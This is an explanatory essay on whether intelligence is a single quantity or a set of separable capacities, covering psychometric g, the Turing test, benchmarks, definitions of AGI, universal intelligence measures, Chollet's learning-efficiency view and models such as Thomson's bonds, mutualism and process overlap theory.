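# Is intelligence one quantity or many? Separable capacities, the Turing test and what a claim of artificial general intelligence must specify

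## Intelligence tests, the Turing test and the term AGI

Psychologists have measured human intelligence with batteries of short tests since the early twentieth century. The question of how to recognise intelligence in a machine has a separate history, which usually starts with a typed guessing game that the British mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950. The two traditions now meet in arguments about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system whose abilities are as broad as a human's. But Krakauer (2026) observes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that AI researchers have debated "general intelligence" largely without reference to the psychologists who had already given the phrase a statistical meaning.

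### Test scores and correlations

A mental test is a set of questions or puzzles of one type, such as defining words, repeating strings of digits or continuing a pattern of shapes. The number of right answers, called the raw score, means little by itself, because thirty words correctly defined might be a poor result or an excellent one. Test-makers therefore try the test on a large sample of people first, and report each later result relative to that sample. For IQ scores, the sample's average is set by convention to 100 and one standard deviation (the typical distance of scores from the average) to 15 points, so a person who scores 115 did better than about 84 per cent of the sample. Unlike a weight in kilograms, an IQ score does not count units of anything.

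The same method can work for machines. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose giving the same tasks to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then reporting the percentage of people the system outperforms.

A correlation describes how scores on two tests go together across a group. The calculation converts each score into the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the average, multiplies each person's two numbers together, and averages the products. Suppose four people score 10, 20, 30 and 40 on a vocabulary test and, in the same order, 12, 10, 16 and 14 on a puzzle test. The first person is 1.34 standard deviations below average on vocabulary and 0.45 below on puzzles, which gives a product of 0.6. The other three products are also 0.6, so the correlation,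 written r, is 0.6. Correlations range from −1 to 1. At 1, one score determines the other exactly, while at 0, knowing a person's vocabulary score doesn't help predict their puzzle score by a straight-line rule. At 0.6, the best straight-line prediction for someone one standard deviation above average on vocabulary is 0.6 of a standard deviation above average on puzzles.

A correlation between test scores describes how they vary together across a group. It cannot be calculated from one person's results, and it would not change if everybody's puzzle score rose by ten points. One machine's high scores on many tests therefore do not show whether those tests correlate.

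### The positive manifold and the first principal component

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests looked quite different. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations among all the tests the positive manifold. Researchers have since found it across many test batteries and populations.

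Ten tests produce 45 correlations, and twenty produce 190. Researchers usually summarize them with the first principal component, the weighted sum of test scores that captures the largest possible share of their variance. Variance is the square of the standard deviation and measures how much people's scores differ. An example with four tests, where every pair correlates at 0.5, shows how the summary works.

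| | Vocabulary | Digits | Shapes | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Digits | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Arithmetic | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Once the scores are in standard deviations, each test has a variance of 1, so the four together have a total variance of 4. The variance of the sum of a person's four scores equals the sum of all sixteen entries in the table, which are four ones and twelve halves, or 10 in total. Bigger weights would inflate the variance, so the standard rule is that the squares of the weights must add up to 1. Four equal weights are then one half each, and the variance of the weighted sum is a quarter of 10, or 2.5. No other weights allowed by this rule give a larger variance, so the first component accounts for 2.5 of the total of 4, or 62.5 per cent.

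The general case follows the same steps. With K tests that all correlate at r (zero or above), the table holds K ones and K(K − 1) entries of r. Dividing their sum by K gives the variance of the first component, 1 + (K − 1)r, and dividing by the total variance, K, gives its share:

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

If the four tests did not correlate at all, the formula would give 1/4, or 25 per cent, which is the baseline for interpreting the 62.5 per cent. With r still at 0.5, the percentage falls as tests are added, to 55 per cent for ten tests and 50.5 per cent for a hundred, so percentages from batteries of different lengths are not directly comparable.

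According to Krakauer, the first component typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in human testing. For a battery of ten equally correlated tests, that range corresponds to correlations between about 0.33 and 0.56. Real correlations are never all equal, but the first component then accounts for at least as much variance as it would if they all equalled their average, because the best weights capture at least as much variance as equal weights.

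The g factor, with g for "general", is the single statistical factor that psychologists extract from a positive manifold. Krakauer uses the first principal component, while other researchers use related techniques of factor analysis. All of these methods summarize the table, and psychologists still dispute whether g corresponds to anything in the mind that causes the scores.

### Turing's game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. Three people play the first version. An interrogator questions a man and a woman, who sit apart from the interrogator and are known only as X and Y, to determine which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to make the interrogator answer wrongly, while the woman tries to help, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell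 the truth. The interrogator receives all answers in typed form, ideally over a teleprinter, so that the players can't be identified by voice.

Turing then has a machine take the man's part and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. Later in the paper he restates the game with a man as the machine's opponent, and gender is no longer part of it. This version is close to what people now mean by the Turing test, a typed conversation in which a judge must tell a machine from a human.

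Jones and Bergen (2025) ran a three-party test in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. The judge saw two chat windows side by side, one with a person and the other with an AI system, and both tried to pass as the human. The judge sent the first message in each window, had five minutes for both conversations together, and then had to name the human. The machine's win rate is the share of games in which the judge picked it as the human. Random guessing would give a win rate of 50 per cent.

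In the two-party version, the judge has a single conversation, with either a machine or a person, and says which it was. Turing mentions a similar game, "with the player B omitted", and compares it to an oral examination that tests whether a pupil understands a subject or has learned it by rote. The two versions are easy to confuse in news reports, but their scores are not equivalent. Jones and Bergen expect the three-party game to be harder for a machine because the judge can compare it directly with a real person, while a two-party judge can only compare it with their idea of how people chat. The three-party judge also knows that exactly one of the two is human. A two-party judge who tends to call everyone human will tend to pass machines too, so a machine's score in that version should be reported alongside how often the same judges call real people human.

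Turing did not set a pass mark. He asked whether an interrogator would be wrong as often with a machine and a person as with a man and a woman, and he predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. People sometimes treat this forecast as a rule that a machine passes if it fools 30 per cent of judges. Jones and Bergen use a stricter standard, under which a machine passes if judges cannot reliably pick out the human. A machine that fooled judges in 30 per cent of a long series of games would fulfil Turing's forecast but fail Jones and Bergen's standard, because the judges would have picked out the human in the other 70 per cent.

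### Benchmarks

Most scores that AI companies publish come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, given to every system under the same conditions so that their results can be compared. Unlike Turing's game, a benchmark usually has no live judge who can follow up an evasive answer. Jones and Bergen describe most current benchmarks as narrow in scope and static, which raises the worry that a high score reflects memorised answers.

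*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) adapts Turing's game by making the machine the judge. It uses 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's experiment. In each pair, a human judge talks to a person in one dialogue and to an AI system in the other, and the program under test must say which is which. Random guessing would get 50 per cent of the pairs right. GPTZero, a commercial detector of machine-written text, got 89.41 per cent right, and Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 got 77.92 per cent. The people who had held the conversations got 54.58 per cent.

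The figure of 77.92 is an average over dissimilar items. Claude Opus 4.6 got 95.80 per cent right when the AI system in the transcript had no special instructions about its character, but only 59.04 per cent when that system was told to play the persona of an introverted young person at home in internet culture. A different mix of transcripts would have given the same model a different average. The percentage is also a raw score. Hager and colleagues can compare theirs with a human result, but that result is one average for all the human judges, so it does not show where a system would rank among individual people, which is the comparison that Burnell and colleagues want.

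Krakauer applies the same analysis to AI models, treating the models as the people and benchmarks as the tests, and calculates correlations and a first component from published results. For eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, he finds an average correlation of 0.90 among four benchmarks and a first component with 92 per cent of the variance, close to the 92.5 per cent given by the formula above. Eight models is a very small sample, though, and the models lack the rough independence of people in a psychologist's sample, because companies build each one to improve on the last.

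### The term AGI

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper on how molecular manufacturing and advanced AI might set off a new arms race. Gubrud defined AGI as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that are usable in nearly any phase of "industrial or military operations" where human intelligence would otherwise be needed. They did not have to resemble the brain or be conscious, as long as they could replace people in jobs such as running a factory or planning a battle.

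Gubrud's phrase did not spread. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel describes how it came up again. "In 2002 or so" he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI with the provisional title "Real AI". Goertzel thought that title too controversial and emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". (Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, date this to 2001.) Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. He did not love the new name but counted its link to the g factor among its strengths. He also saw a problem with the word "general", because every real system will be better at some kinds of problems than at others.

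The book's own description of AGI differs from Gubrud's. It requires a degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control, and the ability to learn to solve problems that the system did not know about when it was created, but it does not mention replacing workers.

Definitions of AGI have changed over time and still differ. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains that the term first appealed to researchers who disliked the field's turn towards single tasks such as chess. When robots kept struggling with doorknobs and laundry, she says, common definitions dropped physical tasks. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous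 systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A 2023 proposal from Google DeepMind has six levels, from "No AI" to "Superhuman". ChatGPT already counted as "emerging AGI" on this scale because it did at least as well as an unskilled person on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, now propose measuring progress across ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition.

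A system could meet one of these definitions and fall far short of another, so people who agree on every fact about it may still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Much of this disagreement depends on two older questions.

The first question is whether intelligence is one quantity or many. On the scalar view, intelligence can be expressed as one number by which any two minds can be ranked. On the bundle view, it is a set of separable capacities, or kinds of cognitive ability, such as memory storage and visual reasoning. A mind can be strong in one capacity and weak in another, so two minds may have no overall ranking. The second question is whether a judge or examiner can find out from language alone how intelligent a machine is.

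## The case for treating intelligence as one quantity

### Evidence from human test scores

The view of intelligence as one quantity began with Spearman (1904). In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, he reported that schoolchildren's results in different subjects were positively correlated, and concluded that some common element must enter into all of them. He thought this element, g, was more than a summary of the correlations. According to Science News' *Essence of g*, he connected it with "mental energy", although he had difficulty defining what it measured or how it worked.

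The correlation between a test and g is called the test's loading. If g were the only thing two tests had in common, the correlation between them would equal the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 would correlate at 0.56. The encyclopedia article *g factor (psychometrics)* gives loadings from 0.48 to 0.83 for a battery of eleven subtests. The square of a loading is the share of a subtest's variance that g accounts for. The eleven squares average 48 per cent, which is within the 40 to 60 per cent that Krakauer reports as typical. However, some pairs of subtests correlate more or less strongly than they would if they shared only g. Digit span (repeating strings of digits) and object assembly both have a loading of 0.56, which predicts a correlation of 0.31, but the correlation in the article's table is 0.14. Object assembly also correlates at 0.58 with a subtest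 whose loading is 0.70, where the predicted correlation is 0.39.

Johnson and Bouchard (2005) recount that the psychologists Raymond Cattell and John Horn argued against general intelligence mainly because they believed that the general factor, g, would vary from one test battery to another. Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues tested that belief in *Just one g* (2004), using one group of people who had taken three different batteries. Because the same people had taken all the tests, the researchers could extract a g factor from each battery and correlate the three factors. Krakauer puts the correlations above 0.95. *Still just 1 g* (2008), a follow-up that repeated the comparison with five batteries, describes the three original factors as completely correlated. A correlation between factors leaves out measurement error and whatever is specific to single tests, so a person's ordinary IQ scores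 on two batteries can still differ.

The nearly identical factors are good evidence that g does not depend on which broad battery is used, though a narrow battery could still mislead. John Carroll, who re-analysed more than 460 data sets for a 1993 survey, thought that the general factor depends partly on the tests that go into it. The similarity between factors also does not establish a single cause, because several theories predict positive correlations among tests (the positive manifold) without one.

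The single number matters in practice because it predicts other outcomes. Alfred Binet's 1905 test, the first modern intelligence test, had thirty short tasks, such as naming parts of the body, counting coins and remembering digits, and its results predicted well how children would do at school. For adult life, the usual reference is the psychologist Linda Gottfredson, whose 1997 work Krakauer cites for the finding that g strongly predicts job performance, educational attainment and health across occupations. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) quote her explanation that g is "the ability to deal with cognitive complexity". On this account, the same ability helps a nurse and an accountant because both must keep taking in complicated information and acting on it.

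However, a single number leaves out some things worth knowing about a person. *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004), which marked the centenary of Spearman's paper, puts g at the top of a hierarchy of abilities but adds that measuring specific abilities refines long-term forecasts. In *Defining intelligence*, Gignac and Szodorai (2024) give a correlation of only about 0.45 between overall intelligence and how much people typically engage in intellectual activity, so intelligence accounts for about a fifth of the variance in engagement. They define human intelligence as a maximal capacity, the best a person can do with a new problem, and exclude habits from the definition.

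### A sum over all environments

An IQ score ranks a person against other people. Legg and Hutter doubt that such a scale would work for machines, because some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the population being compared keeps changing as technology advances. They want an absolute scale, on which a score does not depend on who else took the test. They distil experts' definitions into one of their own, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Reasoning, planning and learning produce this ability, possibly along with capacities that humans lack. The single number measures the ability itself, whether it comes from one capacity or several.

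In Legg and Hutter's set-up, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and the exchange repeats. They use rewards instead of instructions because they cannot assume that a machine understands language, just as a trainer uses treats to show a dog what to do. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and earns a dollar when it is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one head. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent agent works this out after several rounds and changes its guess.

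Universal intelligence, written Υ, adds up an agent's results over every such environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all μ in E

The agent, π, is a rule that gives the next action, or the probabilities of the possible actions, for any history of play. Each μ is an environment in E, the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, a number between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. This K is unrelated to the earlier K, which was the number of tests. Each extra bit halves the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so simple environments count most.

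The weights have to differ, because equal weights on infinitely many environments cannot add up to 1. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They point out that IQ tests also reward this preference. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and then gives 58. Under Legg and Hutter's weights, an agent that bets on simple patterns does better on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and performance in decision making but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

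Suppose only three environments existed. The first rewards the agent for pressing the same button every time, the second for alternating between two buttons, and the third for winning at chess. The numbers in the table below are illustrative (a real program for chess would be far longer), and the table includes a second reference machine for later use.

| Environment | Bits on machine A | Weight | Bits on machine B | Weight | Generalist's reward | Chess program's reward |
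|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One button | 2 | 1/4 | 5 | 1/32 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Alternating buttons | 3 | 1/8 | 3 | 1/8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Chess | 5 | 1/32 | 2 | 1/4 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

On machine A, the generalist scores 0.8/4 + 0.6/8 + 0.1/32, or about 0.28. Although the chess program plays the most complex game perfectly, it scores 0.1/4 + 0.1/8 + 1/32, or about 0.07, which is about a quarter of the generalist's total.

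Legg and Hutter reach the same verdict on Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which they place below a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions led to reward. Learners that remember more steps or plan further ahead score higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, scores highest. It considers every possible environment, weighs each by its simplicity and by the experience so far, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter leave open where people would fall on this scale, but they suspect that people would not score very high because so much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

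Υ is a definition that cannot be used directly as a test, because no program can compute K for every environment. A practical test would have to estimate Υ, for instance by running the agent in randomly generated environments and weighting the results by program length. Legg and Veness (2011) set out to build such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

### The choice of reference machine

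On machine B, chess takes 2 bits to describe and the one-button game takes 5. With the resulting weights, the same generalist scores about 0.13 and the same chess program about 0.27, which reverses their ranking.

Such differences are limited, because any reference machine can simulate another using a translation program of fixed length. Switching machines therefore changes every complexity by at most a constant number of bits, which can be ignored for many purposes in complexity theory. But Υ weights each environment by 2 to the power of minus its complexity, so a change of ten bits multiplies or divides a weight by 1,024.

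*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much the choice of reference machine can distort scores. It describes an environment in which one first action brings maximum reward forever and the other brings none, then chooses a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the weight. An agent scores above 0.999 if it starts with the rewarded action and below 0.001 if it starts with the other, whatever it can do afterwards. Similar constructions can bring a policy of doing nothing arbitrarily close to the top of the scale and AIXI arbitrarily close to zero. The paper, co-written by one of the measure's two inventors, concludes that Υ is "entirely subjective".

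One agent would outrank another whatever the weights if it did at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove in the same paper that this never happens across all computable environments. If two agents ever choose differently, then for either one, some environment leads both to that point and afterwards rewards that agent forever and gives the other nothing. Any ranking therefore comes entirely from the weights, which depend on the choice of reference machine.

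Legg and Hutter recognized the difficulty in 2007 and proposed allowing only simple reference machines. They expected that switching between simple machines would matter little for highly intelligent agents, and they judged that the order of their basic example agents was not very sensitive to natural choices of machine. Leike and Hutter agreed that the machines in their own proofs were unnatural, but they knew of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. An obvious candidate is a machine with short translation programs to and from some standard machine, but this definition still requires choosing the standard machine.

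Requiring short translation programs may not exclude bad machines. One of the constructions makes AIXI follow an arbitrary policy for as long as that policy's expected future reward stays above some threshold. For a threshold of 0.001, imitating the original machine on the altered one takes at most ten extra bits. The 2007 reply makes it plausible that Υ separates a random agent from a good learner on any reasonable machine. The scalar and bundle views disagree about two capable agents with different strengths, and for that case the reply relies on an expectation that neither paper proves.

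### Efficiency in learning

Υ depends only on how well an agent performs, not on how it came to perform well. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) starts from the view that how a system acquires skill matters. Chollet argues that developers can give a system skill at a known task by building in the necessary knowledge or by training it on unlimited data. A chess program made either way may win every match without being able to learn a different game. He therefore defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", and corrects for what the system knew at the start (priors), how much practice it had (experience) and how far the final tasks differ from the practice (generalisation difficulty).

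*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) expresses intelligence as the ratio of the speed at which a system acquires skills to the experience, knowledge and built-in structure it needs to acquire them. Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and both learn to win 90 per cent of rounds in an unfamiliar game, one after 50 rounds of practice and the other after 5,000. By this measure, the first system is more intelligent, even though both are now equally skilled.

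Priors are hard to equalise because a person and a program start from different places. Chollet proposes basing tests on the knowledge that people seem to have from birth, using a list drawn from developmental psychology. Infants expect objects to hold together and persist, and expect some things to pursue goals. They also have a sense of small numbers and of elementary geometry, such as distance and inside versus outside. A fair test would assume this knowledge and nothing that people have to learn, which rules out language, arrow symbols and the concept of a cat. Systems with more built-in knowledge than this should not take the test, and systems with less start at a disadvantage. Chollet designed the puzzles in his ARC benchmark with this in mind.

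For generalisation difficulty he uses the same mathematics of shortest programs as Legg and Hutter. Let S be the shortest program that does well enough in the final evaluation, and T the shortest program that does as well as possible on the practice examples. Then

GD = H(S given T) / H(S)

H(S) is the number of bits needed to describe S from scratch, and H(S given T) is the number needed once T is known. If S needs 1,000 bits from scratch and 200 bits starting from T, the difficulty is 0.2. If T already does well enough in the evaluation, the difficulty is 0 and the task involves no generalisation. A value near 1 means the solution to the practice examples is almost no help. These lengths are no easier to compute than K, so an actual test can only approximate the definition.

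The scheme also separates the learner from what it has learned. For a game-playing neural network, the training algorithm counts as the intelligent system, and the finished network is a "skill program" it produces. A high score for the network is therefore evidence about the training algorithm, but only after the score is corrected for data and built-in knowledge.

Chollet disagrees with Legg and Hutter about universality and compares intelligence to physical fitness. If researchers tested people on running, swimming and basketball throws, he expects that the results would all correlate and factor analysis would produce a physical g. Nobody would infer from this that a very fit person could cope on the surface of Venus. Human thinking is specialised in the same way. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points on a map, but when asked for the longest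 route, they do worse than the very simple rule of always going to the farthest point next. Chollet therefore ties his measure to a stated scope of tasks, recommends the tasks that matter to people, and accepts that the value of each task is subjective. In Υ, the choice of reference machine determines how much each task counts, which makes the choice much harder to see.

Gignac and Szodorai object that learning is only one of many components of human intelligence. They emphasize novelty, holding that a system shows intelligence when it completes tasks that are new to it, and they also fault Legg and Hutter's definition for not requiring that goals be new. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, accepts efficiency in acquiring skills as a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. Chollet intends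 his definition to help researchers build better benchmarks and does not claim that it is the only correct one.

### Three different numbers

Each of the three proposals puts minds on a single scale, and none ranks a mind high for excelling at just one task. They can still give very different results for the same machine. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes the Turing test by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter discuss this machine and do not object to the table. They would call the machine intelligent if it did well across a wide range of environments, because its Υ would then be high. By Chollet's definition it would have almost no intelligence, because its makers supplied the answers in advance and it acquired no skill itself. Spearman's method could not rate the machine until somebody chose a group to compare it with.

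Speed of learning also affects Υ, but only because a slow learner misses some reward while it learns. Legg and Hutter do not count computing resources as part of intelligence. They argue that a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a human would not be more intelligent than the human merely because its brain is smaller. They also allow an agent any amount of built-in knowledge, which Chollet wants to control for. He criticizes ordinary intelligence tests for making many assumptions about what people already know and never listing them.

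If a company trains its next model on twice as much data and the new model does better on a wide range of tasks, the new model probably has a higher Υ than the old one. It is less efficient in Chollet's sense if skill grew by less than the data did. Whether the two models differ in g depends on which other models are compared and how all their scores vary together.

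## The case for intelligence as a set of separable capacities

### Primary abilities, multiple intelligences and the CHC hierarchy

Spearman held that each test measured g plus something unique to that test, so two tests could have only g in common. According to *Intelligence Process vs. Content and Academic Performance* (2022), critics have attacked this claim for a century, and the correlations support them. Kovacs and Conway (2019), in *What Is IQ?*, point out that vocabulary and reading comprehension correlate more strongly with each other than either does with mental rotation (picturing an object from another angle). Psychologists use the term "group factor" for what such a cluster of tests shares beyond g.

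In 1938 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone described intelligence mainly in terms of group factors. He listed seven primary mental abilities: verbal comprehension, word fluency, number, spatial visualisation, associative memory, perceptual speed and reasoning. He disagreed with Spearman partly about method. Many different sets of factors can fit the same table of correlations equally well. Spearman extracted the largest common factor first, while Thurstone looked for factors that each mattered to a few tests and hardly at all to the rest. But Thurstone's abilities correlated with one another, and he later allowed for a general factor to account for those correlations.

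Howard Gardner went further in *Frames of Mind* (1983), proposing seven separate intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily, interpersonal (understanding others) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). His evidence came mainly from brain-damaged patients, prodigies and the skills that different cultures value, and much less from test scores. Such cases can show that a talent sometimes occurs without the others, but not that the talents are independent in most people. Test scores suggest that several of them are not. If linguistic, logical and spatial intelligence were independent, scores on tests of them would have correlations near zero, but *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) describes the correlations among cognitive tests as invariably positive. Most IQ batteries don't test musical or bodily skill, so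 Gardner could still be right that these are largely separate, but critics then ask why they should count as intelligences rather than talents.

Most psychologists who study test scores now use a compromise, Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which has three levels. The lowest level contains narrow abilities, such as memory span. The middle level contains broad abilities, including fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), crystallised knowledge (what a person has learned) and visual processing. The top level is g, which accounts for the correlations among the broad abilities. Krakauer notes that Hendrycks and colleagues based a 2025 definition of AGI on this theory.

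CHC theory fits poorly with the view that intelligence is only g or only a set of separate abilities. If every broad ability had a loading of 0.8 on g, then g would account for 64 per cent of the variance in each. The remaining 36 per cent would correspond to a standard deviation of 0.6, or 9 IQ points. If those remainders were independent, the gap between two of a person's broad abilities would have a standard deviation of about 13 points. Nearly a third of people would have a gap larger than that, and a single score would leave out a good deal about them. But the two abilities would also correlate at 0.64, so they would be far from independent.

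The hierarchy doesn't settle what g is, either. In *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (2021), Conway, Kovacs and colleagues call CHC an excellent model of how abilities correlate but deny that it is a psychological theory. Gignac and Szodorai favour a multidimensional model of both human and artificial intelligence, but still describe AGI as the variance a system's performances share.

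### Thomson's random elements

In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson used dice to show that positive correlations between test scores do not need a single cause. This weakens the best argument for the scalar view, which starts from those correlations, known as the positive manifold.

Suppose the mind contains N small elements, which Thomson called bonds. People differ in the strength of each one, the strengths are independent of one another, and each has a variance of 1. A test draws on a random fraction p of the elements, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths. Variances of independent quantities add up, so the test has a variance of pN. A second test makes its own random draw of the same size. About p × p × N elements will appear in both draws, and only these make the two scores vary together, so the covariance (how far two scores vary together, before any conversion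 to standard deviations) is about p²N. Dividing by the variance gives the correlation:

r = p²N / pN = p

If there are 1,000 elements and each test has a probability p of one half of using any given element, each test uses about 500 elements, and any two tests share about 250 and correlate at about 0.5. In a battery of ten such tests, each element has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being used in all ten, so only about one element would be common to the whole battery. The first principal component would still account for 55 per cent of the variance.

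When the fractions differ, the correlation is √(p₁p₂), a result derived in *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025). A test that draws on 64 per cent of the elements and another that draws on 49 per cent will correlate at 0.56, as did the earlier pair with g loadings of 0.8 and 0.7, the square roots of those fractions. Test scores cannot tell the two accounts apart. *Measuring mental capacity* (2013) says the models are statistically indistinguishable but have radically different implications for how the brain works.

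Tredoux, who sides with Spearman, thinks Thomson merely cut g into pieces. He argues that an element that can add points on any test is already a bit of general ability, so a model with thousands of them assumes what it was supposed to explain. He also objects that chance plays little part in the model, because the fraction of elements each test draws on is a property of the test. He has a point, since a person's total over all the elements does behave like g. But the elements vary separately, so two people can reach the same total with different strengths.

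Other objections concern the evidence. Van der Maas and colleagues list three that Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised. Some very narrow tests load highly on g, although they should draw on few elements. Forward and backward digit span correlate only modestly, although one would expect them to overlap heavily. And brain damage sometimes causes very specific impairments, whereas if elements were scattered at random over all tests, it should lower performance a little on every test. Eysenck (1987), in *Thomson's "Bonds" or Spearman's "Energy"*, adds that simple reaction-time tasks should hardly correlate with IQ on this theory, but that they correlate quite highly after correction for samples with a restricted range of ability, such as students. Conway and colleagues object that nobody tied the bonds to actual mental processes and that simple sampling does not explain broad abilities.

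### Mutualism and process overlap

Van der Maas and colleagues propose a different mechanism, in which capacities start out uncorrelated and strengthen one another as they develop. For example, a better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, which in turn make that memory more efficient. They compare the mind to a lake. If clean water, plants and fish all promote one another, lakes that do well on one measure will tend to do well on the others, even though no single "lake factor" causes the correlation.

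In their model, each process grows quickly at first and then levels off:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ, summed over all j other than i

Here xᵢ is the current level of process i, aᵢ its speed of growth, and Kᵢ the limit it would reach alone. (This K is a biological limit, unrelated to the earlier uses of the letter.) Mᵢⱼ is the help that process i gets from process j. Growth stops when

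xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

The main simulation had 16 processes with every M set to 0.05, so each process ends at its own limit plus 5 per cent of the sum of the other fifteen's final levels. If all the limits are 3, every process ends at 12, because 3 + 0.05 × 15 × 12 = 12. Raising one limit by 1 raises that process's final level by about 1.14 and each of the others by about 0.19.

The researchers gave 1,000 simulated people independent limits and let the processes develop. The final levels correlated at about 0.5, and a single factor fitted them well. When the researchers removed the mutual help, the correlations fell to around zero. When they left it out but made the limits correlate at 0.5, as a g theorist would, they got almost the same pattern as with mutualism. The mutualism result also held when some of the processes hindered one another.

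When simulated mental processes boosted one another's growth strongly within four groups and weakly between them, four broad factors emerged with a general factor above them, much as in CHC theory. Weakening the links between groups further brings the model close to Gardner's independent intelligences. In this model, whether a mind looks like one quantity or several depends on how much its capacities strengthen one another during development. The simulations show that mutualism can produce the observed correlations, but not that children's minds actually develop this way.

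*Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) starts from the processes people use during a test. Some are specific, such as verbal or spatial processes. Others are executive processes, which keep attention on the task, hold a goal in mind and suppress distractions. Many kinds of test need executive processes, so weak ones act as a bottleneck. Someone with great verbal skill will still answer badly if they lose track of the question.

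Conway and colleagues express the bottleneck by multiplying two probabilities, one for the executive part of a question and one for the specific part. For someone with a 30 per cent chance of managing the executive part, raising the chance on the verbal part from 50 to 90 per cent raises the chance of a right answer from 15 to only 27 per cent. For someone with a 95 per cent chance on the executive part, the same improvement raises it from about 48 to 86 per cent. Specific strengths therefore make less difference when executive ability is low, and the theory predicts that tests will correlate more strongly among people of low ability. The evidence for that pattern is mixed. *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection* (2021) reports that a meta-analysis found the tendency, but that only a little over half of the studies it reviewed directly confirmed it.

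Conway and colleagues simulated 1,000 people, each with 200 independent processes, 50 of them executive, to see whether the theory could produce g. No single process entered every test item, yet a standard model with three broad abilities and g above them fitted the scores well in all 200 runs. In the simulation, three kinds of executive process each accounted for a separate part of g, but when the researchers re-analysed three earlier data sets, only one measure of executive function did so. They attribute this largely to the methods of the earlier studies. They may be right, but the prediction remains unconfirmed. An experiment in *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (2023) gives the theory more support. Placing extra demands on people's executive processes lowered their scores on a hard test of pattern completion, while placing extra demands on their storage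 of words or images did not.

If process overlap theory is right, g is an index. Kovacs and Conway compare it to socioeconomic status, which summarises income, education and social standing but doesn't cause them. An index can still predict outcomes very well, so g's ability to predict school and job performance doesn't show that it is a cause. Broad indices built from the same correlated abilities will also agree with one another, as the g factors from different test batteries do.

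Those who consider g a cause can reply that none of this rules it out. Tredoux asks why many hidden elements should be preferable to one hidden factor, and he thinks it still needs explaining why vocabulary and abstract puzzles both load heavily on g. *Getting Spearman off the Skyhook* (2016), a reply to Kovacs and Conway, suggests a middle position: the positive manifold may be a composite biologically but is probably the expression of a real trait psychologically. Many separate properties of the brain could combine into something that then affects every test. Van der Maas and colleagues object that researchers have proposed processing speed, working memory and brain size as the basis of g without agreeing on any of them, though a cause may exist before anyone has identified it.

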